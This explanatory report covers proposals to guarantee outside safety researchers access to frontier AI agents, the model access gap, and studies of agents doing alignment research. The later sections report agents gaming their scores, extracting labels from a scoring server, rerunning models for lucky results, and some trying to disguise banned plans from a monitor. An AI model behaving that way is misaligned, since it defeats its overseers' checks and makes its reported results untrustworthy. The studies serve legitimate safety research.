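# Proposals to guarantee outside safety researchers a share of frontier automated research capacity

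## What automated research capacity is and who holds it

Automated research capacity is the research that AI agents can do for a person or organization. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code terminal and a web browser, so it can carry out tasks that take hundreds of steps. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They now run many of these agents to help build the next generation of models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up the work.

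Some people who work on AI safety want part of this automated research capacity to go to researchers the developers don't employ. Their proposals differ in detail, but the common idea is that a developer or government would have to reserve a stated amount of model access, agent running time and computing for outside safety groups. As of late November 2026, no developer or government has publicly reserved a fixed share, though companies do give some outside groups access to their models.

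### How an agent does research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as a cycle. Researchers generate and rank ideas, design experiments to test the best ones (which includes writing code and gathering data), run the experiments, and analyse the results, which then suggest new ideas. An agent can take over any one of these steps or the whole cycle.

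Suppose a researcher wants a better monitor, a model that reads what another AI agent does and flags signs of sabotage. She gives an agent a folder of recorded sessions, some with planted sabotage, and asks it to increase the share of sabotage the monitor catches without adding false alarms. The agent reads the existing code and past results, then proposes a change, such as letting the monitor see a whole session instead of only the last action. It writes the code, runs the test, and reads the scores. If the catch rate has risen only because the monitor now flags nearly everything, the agent has to notice this, drop the change and try another. It can repeat this process dozens of times overnight, and ten copies can test ten different changes at once.

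Monitoring is a fair example because so much of it is tinkering. A member of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wrote in a personal post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, that there are many small things to vary (the prompt, the training recipe, the mix of data) and that few of them need a major new insight. The post distinguishes automating a procedure that people have already worked out from automating research itself, including the ideas. The author thought the first was possible then, but was much more sceptical about the second.

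How much an agent gets done depends on the model, the computing power that runs it, the computing power its experiments use, and the people who set the question and check the answer.

Stronger models finish longer tasks with fewer mistakes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated in interviews and polls that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had estimated a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. There are good reasons to distrust the size of both estimates, but it is plausible that the newer model raised productivity further.

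Inference compute, the computing that runs a trained model, limits how many agents can work and for how long. The natural unit is the agent-hour, one agent running for one hour, though OpenAI counts in agent-workdays of eight hours. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI estimated that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 agent-hours per person per day. This figure means little unless we also know which model was running and how fast.

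Experiment compute is used for the training runs and tests that the agents design. Rewording the monitor's prompt takes little of it, retraining the monitor takes more, and an experiment on how a large model picks up bad habits in training can take an enormous amount. OpenAI calls compute a limiting factor that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), cites leading researchers who guess that a developer with the world's most brilliant staff but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than it does today. However, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California) saw no sign that experiment compute would hold up progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes this finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating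 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, along with METR's warning that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic has a great deal of compute, and a university group with a few dozen chips would hit the limit much sooner.

People are the scarce input inside the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that as Claude, Anthropic's model, produced more code, human review became the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. Chan and colleagues expect human work to shift towards verifying that agents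 have designed and run experiments correctly.

Defining the research task is also hard. The Apollo Research post dismisses the plan of telling a powerful model to "solve alignment" (to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) because the instruction is too vague, people may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and they would first need a reason to trust the model. So somebody has to write well-scoped projects in advance, with measures of success that an agent cannot easily game.

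### Using a model and studying it

Outside researchers may want access to a model for two purposes. Access to use lets them have the model do their own research work, and access to study lets them examine its internals, training and behaviour.

METR has had access both to use companies' models and to study them. Companies it works with have given it model access and tokens (the small units of text that models process, and by which companies price their use), which METR spends on evaluations, research and engineering, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. For example, METR's engineers use this access when they have a model write code for METR's own projects. Anthropic also gave METR access to study its models and internal data for about 11 weeks between mid-August and late October 2026. METR's researchers reviewed scores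 for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

A developer can freely let outside researchers use its models while restricting their access to study them, or the reverse. Studying a model can require confidential data that the company guards closely. Using a model requires much less disclosure, since the researcher need never see how it works, but at scale it takes up computing that the company could use itself. The proposals for a guaranteed share are mainly about use. Some research needs both kinds of access. A group that uses agents to probe the newest model for hidden goals needs access to the model that runs the agents and to the model being studied, which may be the same one. METR's tokens also serve both purposes, since evaluating a model is a way of studying it.

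### How much research the developers have automated

Almost all figures on automated research capacity come from the companies. Pistillo and colleagues complain that developers disclose such information voluntarily, sporadically and using their own metrics, and the two sets of numbers below support this.

Anthropic rates its research and engineering work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "collaborates" when it does large chunks under close direction while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. It "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's own rating was that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and Claude did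 not operate fully autonomously in any measured part of it. Anthropic also estimated that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August, and by November it credited Claude with more than 90% of the code it merged.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, OpenAI reported in the same post that over the preceding six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

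OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), a second post under the same main title. The post sorts the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs. The table compares the October numbers, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, with earlier ones. All of them are OpenAI's own estimates.

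| OpenAI's measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks worth 2–4 hours of human work that agents finish unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks worth 4–8 hours that agents finish unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involve watching a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing software for running models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agent time also rose, to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. Pistillo and colleagues in one place give that figure per workday of human labour,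 whereas Infobae gives it per calendar day. If Infobae is right, growth since August has been faster than the rise from 3.1 to 5.7 suggests.

Research ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Their colleagues in later-stage training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

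None of these figures measures research itself. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a member of METR's staff, used this figure to estimate uplift, the number of times faster a researcher works with AI help than without it. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he estimated an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

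Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and people's poor calibration on such questions.

The deepest outside check so far is METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. It judged that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, chiefly by assisting people and only to a small degree by working alone. The twelvefold gains that staff reported need not conflict with this estimate, because they describe people's speed at their own tasks rather than the pace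 at which the company's models improve. Still, the gap is a reason not to convert survey answers into research output. Anthropic could redact whatever it chose from the public version of the review, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Who is outside, and who directs the agents

Outside safety groups are nonprofits, university groups, companies and independent researchers who work on AI safety and are not employed by a frontier developer. METR, one of the best known, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. Apollo Research has tested the automated reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, by planting failures in real records of agent work and counting how many the reviewers missed. GovAI, where Alan Chan works, studies policy.

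Safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has a partnership with METR. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Pistillo and colleagues address their recommendations to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is probably the same centre under a new name.

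Outside safety groups have researchers with questions to study, and they can pay to use released models. But the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased, so outsiders work with weaker ones. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, concedes in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens within the frontier labs, which makes it hard for outsiders even to judge its pace.

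The developers put some of this capacity into safety. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's count of documented contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any of its research categories. How much compute goes to such work is harder to establish. METR's review of Anthropic was meant to verify how much compute the company allocates to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this item dropped out of scope midway.

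An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing capacity given up by one project passes to others inside the company unless someone has reserved it for another use beforehand. In August the company confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. Within a week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training experiments OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of that lost capacity went to other models. OpenAI's interpretation is that compute stays valuable and flexible when new controls arrive, and can be put to other uses within its research.

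OpenAI stresses that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. Those people answer to OpenAI, just as the people who supervise Anthropic's 30,000 agents answer to Anthropic. Because developers control this labour, the proposals for a guaranteed share concern who else gets to direct it.

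## How outside researchers fall behind, and the case for closing the gap

An AI developer's own staff usually have better agents than anyone outside the company can get. In *Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Cleo Nardo named this difference the model access gap and argued that closing it should be one of the AI safety community's top priorities over the following 6 to 12 months. Nardo defines model access parity as insiders getting less than 1.2 times the uplift from AI that outsiders get. For instance, if AI makes a company's own researchers three times as fast, parity requires that it make outside researchers more than 2.5 times as fast.

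The case for parity rests on the premise that a group's output will depend more and more on the agents it can run. With parity, outsiders could direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour at whatever work they thought would best help the arrival of advanced AI go well. Without it, they would work with public models, which Nardo expected to trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Because AI progress is speeding up, a delay of that length would set them back further over time. Nardo thought parity might be more valuable than a tenfold increase in the staff of outside organisations. The gap was still fairly small in mid-2026, but Nardo expected it to grow by default and suspected that whatever arrangement companies settled into would be hard to change later.

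Nardo's outsiders are mainly safety researchers, auditors, forecasters and grantmakers. They don't include the general public or companies that trail the leader, which have their own models. Nardo also sets governments aside, because they can pressure developers in ways a nonprofit can't.

### Five causes of the gap

Nardo ranks five causes of the gap by how severe they are likely to be and puts non-release first. A company may never release its best model, or may release it only to partners such as the military or hardware suppliers. In late June 2026 the public could not buy access to the most powerful internal models, and as far as Nardo knew, almost no outside safety groups had access either. Anthropic had, however, given some cyber defenders access to its restricted Mythos models through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software is so important that a successful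 attack on it could be catastrophic.

Nardo gave a maybe 10% chance that this would be the last generation of models nearly anyone could buy, and thought it more likely than not that companies would keep superhuman AI researchers to themselves until they had built superintelligence. A reader objected that a company can't keep its revenue growing without selling better models. Nardo replied that revenue might keep growing for a while as more customers adopted existing models, and that private demonstrations could keep investors interested.

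So far the evidence favors the reader's view, since Anthropic has gone on releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which METR evaluated before deployment. But Anthropic has also kept some back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using an unreleased Model 2 heavily in August, and that the company described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without planning to release. The Indian Express reports that Models 3 and 4 followed, with training runs that ended between August and October. By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to an Axios report that I know of through its summary in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026). Freedom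 Bunker is a partisan site that treats the insiders' warnings as scaremongering.

Outside researchers also fall behind because of release lag, when a company releases a model only after its staff have had it for some time. Before the Mythos models, successive models differed so little that a few extra weeks with the older one hardly mattered. Nardo expects lags to lengthen, mainly because governments, which move slowly, are taking a larger part in release decisions, and partly because stronger models need more vetting and safeguards. Companies' desire for revenue pushes them to release sooner.

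Safeguards can hold back outside researchers even when a model is on general sale. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which screen conversations for forbidden subjects. Nardo had not seen outside safety researchers complain about refusals, and thought that identity checks on customers would probably solve the problem if it arose. Several replies to the post described such problems. A researcher at Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, wrote that cyber safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" for the group's work. Someone at Forethought, a research organisation, found that Claude Fable 5 blocked strategy work reasonably often, even though the work was only reviewing documents and thinking things through. A METR employee said that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad"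 for METR's ability to measure AI research. Apollo Research had no access to a version of Fable without the strict classifiers on AI research. These are individual reports, and another commenter had put about two million tokens of interpretability work on small models through Fable with no trouble.

Insiders often work without such limits. Alan Chan of GovAI and Sam Manning say companies have repeatedly failed to deploy internal safeguards (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Outside organisations can apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for looser limits on cybersecurity work, but one participant in the discussion under Nardo's post could not recall an equivalent programme for AI research.

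Cost and rate limits are the fourth cause. Nardo expects prices to rise because newer models take more chips to run and those chips have increasingly valuable other uses. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users, so they could do much more even with the same model.

The last cause is that outsiders lack fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on examples of a particular task. Company staff can fine-tune models for their own coding and engineering. Nardo doubts that outsiders lose much without it, because skill at a company's tasks should carry over to similar work elsewhere. It may carry over less well to policy analysis or to reasoning that is hard to check, and for these Nardo suggests that outsiders write test tasks for the companies to train on. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood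 Research agreed with Nardo's thesis but pointed out that fine-tuning and a view of the model's internals matter much more to people who study models. He considers access for studying models about as important as access for using them.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Several of these causes affected outside researchers within a single month. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which went first to Project Glasswing in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic limited how Fable, the public model, handled requests about building AI models, and hid these limits from users. Hidden limits are worse for a researcher than open refusals, because the researcher can't tell whether a poor answer is the model's best effort or a result of the limits. One commenter on Nardo's post stopped using Fable for such research, fearing that it was silently spoiling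 answers it had not refused.

Anthropic then reversed the hidden limits, but visible ones remained. Users who later discussed them described refusals and sudden switches to an older Opus model, sometimes for slight reasons. One user was switched to Opus immediately after asking Fable about a Forethought paper's claim that the human brain is undertrained by the standards of AI models. Another triggered the safeguard when Fable's answer about alternative model designs reached spiking neural networks, which imitate nerve cells more closely than ordinary neural networks do. In that case the filter may have been for biology rather than AI research, but the users could only guess.

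After the reversal, the US government issued an export-control directive, and Anthropic withdrew Fable very soon after its public release (a day or so, as one commenter remembered it). The model returned after the government lifted the directive.

A company's promise alone would not have preserved an outside safety group's access, because Anthropic could change its own limits but could not offer the model against a government order. One participant in the discussion recalled that independent researchers could get unreleased models fairly easily in the GPT-4 era, and warned that such access may now need government approval. Nardo was already thinking about model access before the Mythos models appeared, and would have named security as the main obstacle for outside groups at that time. Instead, Anthropic picked Glasswing's members for their importance to infrastructure, and soon afterwards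 the obstacle became, in Nardo's loose description, "US citizenship or something".

### Why the same delay costs more later

To estimate the effect of a lag, Nardo used figures from a forecasting model by AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The model projects uplift in software research as AI passes a series of milestones. An automated coder could take over a company's coding, TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) would match or beat leading human experts at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence would go far beyond them. The table gives Nardo's figures, with the original question marks, and adds the ratio between insiders' and outsiders' uplift.

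| Date and milestone | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders 3 months behind | Ratio | Outsiders 6 months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 (automated coder) | 2.8x | 2x? | 1.4 | 1.5x? | 1.9 |
| February 2029 (TED-AI) | 84x | 9x | 9 | 3.3x | 25 |
| May 2029 (superintelligence) | 1,700x | 84x | 20 | 9x | 189 |

In February 2029, insiders would work 84 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders with a three-month lag would work 9 times as fast. The outside group would need about nine times as many people to keep up, close to the tenfold increase in staff that Nardo used as a comparison. With a six-month lag, it would need 25 times as many. By May 2029, it would need 20 times as many people with the three-month lag and 189 times as many with the six-month lag.

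All of these numbers come from one curve read at different dates. The outsiders' 84x in May 2029 is the insiders' 84x from February, and both 9x entries are the curve's value for November 2028. Uplift rises from 3.3x in August 2028 to 9x in November, 84x in February 2029 and 1,700x in May, so it multiplies by about 3, then 9, then 20 over successive three-month periods.

A fixed lag leaves outside researchers proportionally further behind when the growth rate of uplift rises. If uplift grew at a steady exponential rate, it would multiply by the same factor every three months, and a group three months behind would always trail by that factor, perhaps near the 1.4 in the first row. If uplift at time T is U(T) = U₀e^(gT) and the lag is δ, the ratio U(T)/U(T − δ) equals e^(gδ), which does not depend on the date. In the AI Futures projection, the growth rate g itself rises, so the ratio rises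 too.

Nardo expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders will work in areas where AI helps less than it does in software research. The correction could be large. Suppose AI speeds up only half of a safety researcher's work, while the other half, such as choosing questions and judging results, takes as long as before. An uplift of 84x on the first half then makes her about 2 times as fast overall, and an uplift of 9x makes her 1.8 times as fast. The gap falls from a ratio of 9 to 1.1, which is within Nardo's threshold for parity. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of her work, the overall speedups are 9x and 5x, a ratio of 1.8.

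A reader of Kwa's estimate of coding uplift made a similar point about software teams, which can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. However, the argument is weaker in the rows with the largest ratios, because a system that beats leading experts at nearly everything would presumably speed up the choosing and judging as well.

### The gap in measured models

The forecast can now be compared with some measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts Anthropic's public and internal models on a single scale, AECI. This is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could use it.

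Jacob Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), calculated the gap between the best internal and best public model for each day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 if he included the few weeks when Fable was off the market. The increase is small when averaged over seven months, but all of it came from the weeks when outsiders had no access to Fable.

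Anthropic had estimated that its models were earlier improving by about 15.5 points a year, so 5 points are about four months of progress at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, METR's central estimate for the past year, this rough conversion puts the public about two months behind Anthropic's staff on average, less than the three to six months Nardo expected. The public was probably further behind the best-placed insiders, since some teams likely had each model before most of their colleagues.

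Index points don't measure uplift, though. The closest thing to an uplift comparison is the pair of staff estimates that put the gain from Anthropic's best internal model at about double the gain from Mythos 5. If staff inflated both estimates by the same factor, the ratio would still be about 2, well above Nardo's threshold of 1.2. Most outside safety groups never had access to Mythos 5. But the polls were informal and months apart, so I would not rely on the ratio.

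The gap also limits what outsiders can know about how fast AI is progressing. thezvi points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, and its comparison covers only Anthropic.

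### Reasons to close the gap

Greenblatt expects most safety labour, weighted by quality, to be outside the leading company when it matters most. He addresses the argument to safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Only one company can be in the lead, so a given employee will probably turn out to work for one that isn't. Even the leading company's safety staff may lose access to its best models if it restricts them to a shrinking and possibly secret group. If outsiders have good access, all of these people could at least leave and continue their work elsewhere.

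This depends on several companies staying close to one another. If one pulled far ahead and hired most of the field, few researchers would be left outside it. A share reserved for outside safety groups would also help researchers at trailing companies only if they were willing to move.

Greenblatt also gives a practical reason for optimism. To let outsiders fine-tune a model, a company has to stop them from misusing it or extracting its secrets. He thinks companies will want the same protections against their own employees, because they will rely less on trusting staff. Once a company has built these protections, outside access becomes easier to provide.

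Outsiders can also do work that a company would not commission. Nardo's list of possible recipients includes groups that study how to verify a slowdown in AI development, for instance by checking hardware or tracking covert data centres. A company in a race has little reason to put its agents on that, or to look for evidence that it has crossed one of its own red lines. After METR's review, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had invited the review and said it would publish its own analysis, but METR's staff could draw the conclusion publicly before the company did. METR's access was mostly for study, but strong agents could speed up the work of sifting that kind of evidence.

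Some writers want to close the gap for everyone. Brinton would restrict companies' internal research to publicly released models, and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require them to deploy a model publicly for 90 days before using it to build its successor. Nardo wants parity for a chosen set of outsiders and was much less sure how to get it. Nardo gave a planned sequel the working title "I can't think of good interventions for ensuring third-party model access."

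### Objections and replies

Every additional user is another way for a model to leak or be misused. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, the credentials that let software call a model. The key was for public models, and one for an unreleased model would have been much more valuable. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave a related reason for the company's redactions of METR's report, saying the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His concern applies more to letting outsiders study a model than to letting them use it.

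Greenblatt thinks that if far fewer outsiders than employees have access, say a fifth as many, a company can arrange things so that the actual risk of misuse barely increases. The fifth is only an illustration, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a large company. But METR and the UK AISI already work with models before release, and Project Glasswing shows that Anthropic will give a restricted model to outside organisations when it sees enough reason to. Vetting and security conditions could reduce the risk further.

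Some commenters on Nardo's post thought groups with special access should keep quiet about it, because publicity attracts hackers and prompts other groups to ask for the same access. Others worried that an evaluator might be unable to say publicly that a company had refused it the access it needed. I think the second group is right, at least for models already on sale, because a company can easily turn down a few more requests.

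Another objection is that outside agents could speed up AI capabilities. Work that makes agents more reliable or easier to supervise also makes them more useful, and published results are available to every developer. Nardo's proposal limits this somewhat by leaving out trailing AI companies. The proposed scale is also modest compared with Anthropic's own 30,000 or so agents. A reserved share could slightly slow a developer's capability research if it used computing meant for that research, but not if it used computing that would otherwise serve paying customers.

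Safety staff inside the company may make better use of the same capacity than outside researchers would. They know how the company trained the model, they can test an idea on the real training process, and they can get it adopted. METR relied on this kind of knowledge in its review, working most closely with two Anthropic employees who it believed knew more than anyone else about measuring the speed-up.

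This objection is convincing for research that has to end in a change to a company's own training, and it is a reason to place some outsiders inside companies. It is much weaker for auditing or forecasting, where independence is part of the value. Insiders also have too few people to direct the agents they already have, so giving them more agents may add little. Outside groups bring more people to set tasks and check results.

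Finally, funders could buy access at market prices, which would make reserving it unnecessary. Nardo partly agrees. Philanthropists could spend billions of dollars on AI labour, and could invest in computing beforehand so that their funds grow as prices rise. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a group of 20 would spend $12 million over 250 working days, which is a lot for a nonprofit but manageable for a large funder.

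However, researchers can't buy access to a model that isn't for sale, and money may not get them past a classifier or a rate limit. The objection is therefore much stronger against giving computing away than against guaranteeing access. Nardo hopes companies will sell outsiders access to their best internal models with no markup. If funders still couldn't cover the bill, Nardo would lobby companies or governments for subsidies, and expects that to go better once outside groups can show what they achieved with paid access.

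## What AI agents have achieved in safety research

Outside safety groups have published few of the results that Nardo thinks would help them win subsidies. Most of the evidence that agents can do useful safety research comes from Anthropic, where teams of Claude agents outscored people in two studies this year. Independent researchers who set agents more open-ended questions got much worse results. Anthropic's agents worked on problems where a program could score every attempt, while the independent researchers needed experts to judge the agents' work. This difference also affects how much capacity a small team could use.

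### Learning from a weak teacher

Anthropic's first study, from spring 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they use a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the advanced system. The small model labels examples, with some errors, and the larger model trains on those labels. The goal is to make the larger model outperform the small one.

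Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best achievable score − teacher's score)

The best achievable score is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the larger model would be right 80% of the time with correct labels. A student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

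The student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Both models were small and open-weight (anyone can download them), and a training run took under two hours. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each in its own isolated computing environment. They could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code and submit predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

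The comparison of 97% with 23% probably overstates the agents' advantage. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test data became practice data, as the authors acknowledge. The agents also worked several times more hours than two people can in a week, and they were free to invent methods while the two authors tuned existing ones.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new problems. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary published in April, the best one scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this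 the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have had a production trial.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The authors had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries it caught.

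People still made some decisions that mattered. The team of agents did much better when each agent started from a different, deliberately vague direction, because agents that chose their own directions soon converged on the same few ideas. Agents did worse when given a step-by-step workflow. Anthropic also says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result doesn't make its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

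### Repairing ten known failures

In August Anthropic published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents repair ten failures in small open-weight models. The failures included sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards). For each failure, a few agents surveyed the literature, then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up and submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude that looked for forbidden shortcuts such as training on test questions. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and got back a score.

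The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the authors calculated how much of the distance between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the new method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the n-th root of their product for n benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

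The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

The human figures come from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The authors then implemented and scored these ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

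Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. The researchers could propose methods but couldn't test and revise them, while the agents learned from each failed attempt. The agents' figure is also the best score among roughly 150 methods, and because the scores are noisy, it is partly luck. A method scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, which probably also hurt the researchers, since only the agents could revise a method that failed this check and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero.

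The check was also too insensitive to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The repaired models scored lower on following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to be chance, but drops in all ten cases suggest that the repairs made the models worse at following instructions.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from expert guidance. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. They conclude that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them to good methods. That is plausible for failures that already have an established literature, which these agents read before they began.

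A post-run monitor confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods that agents tried. Most of those agents had rerun the same model, hoping for a better score by chance. Some tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor, but none of those attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard. The paper warns that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, and one researcher working the full eight hours cost $1,200. The $960 excludes the chips for training and the staff time spent building the benchmarks and the agents' working environment.

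In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, so the gap could be wider on other tests. Outside groups can't repeat this experiment, because it needs a partly trained version of a commercial model.

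### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that can't be scored automatically. The group was based mainly at Princeton and included UK AISI staff. An agent received the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, so it couldn't find the answer online. The researchers who wrote the paper had spent months on the question, and they graded what the agent wrote.

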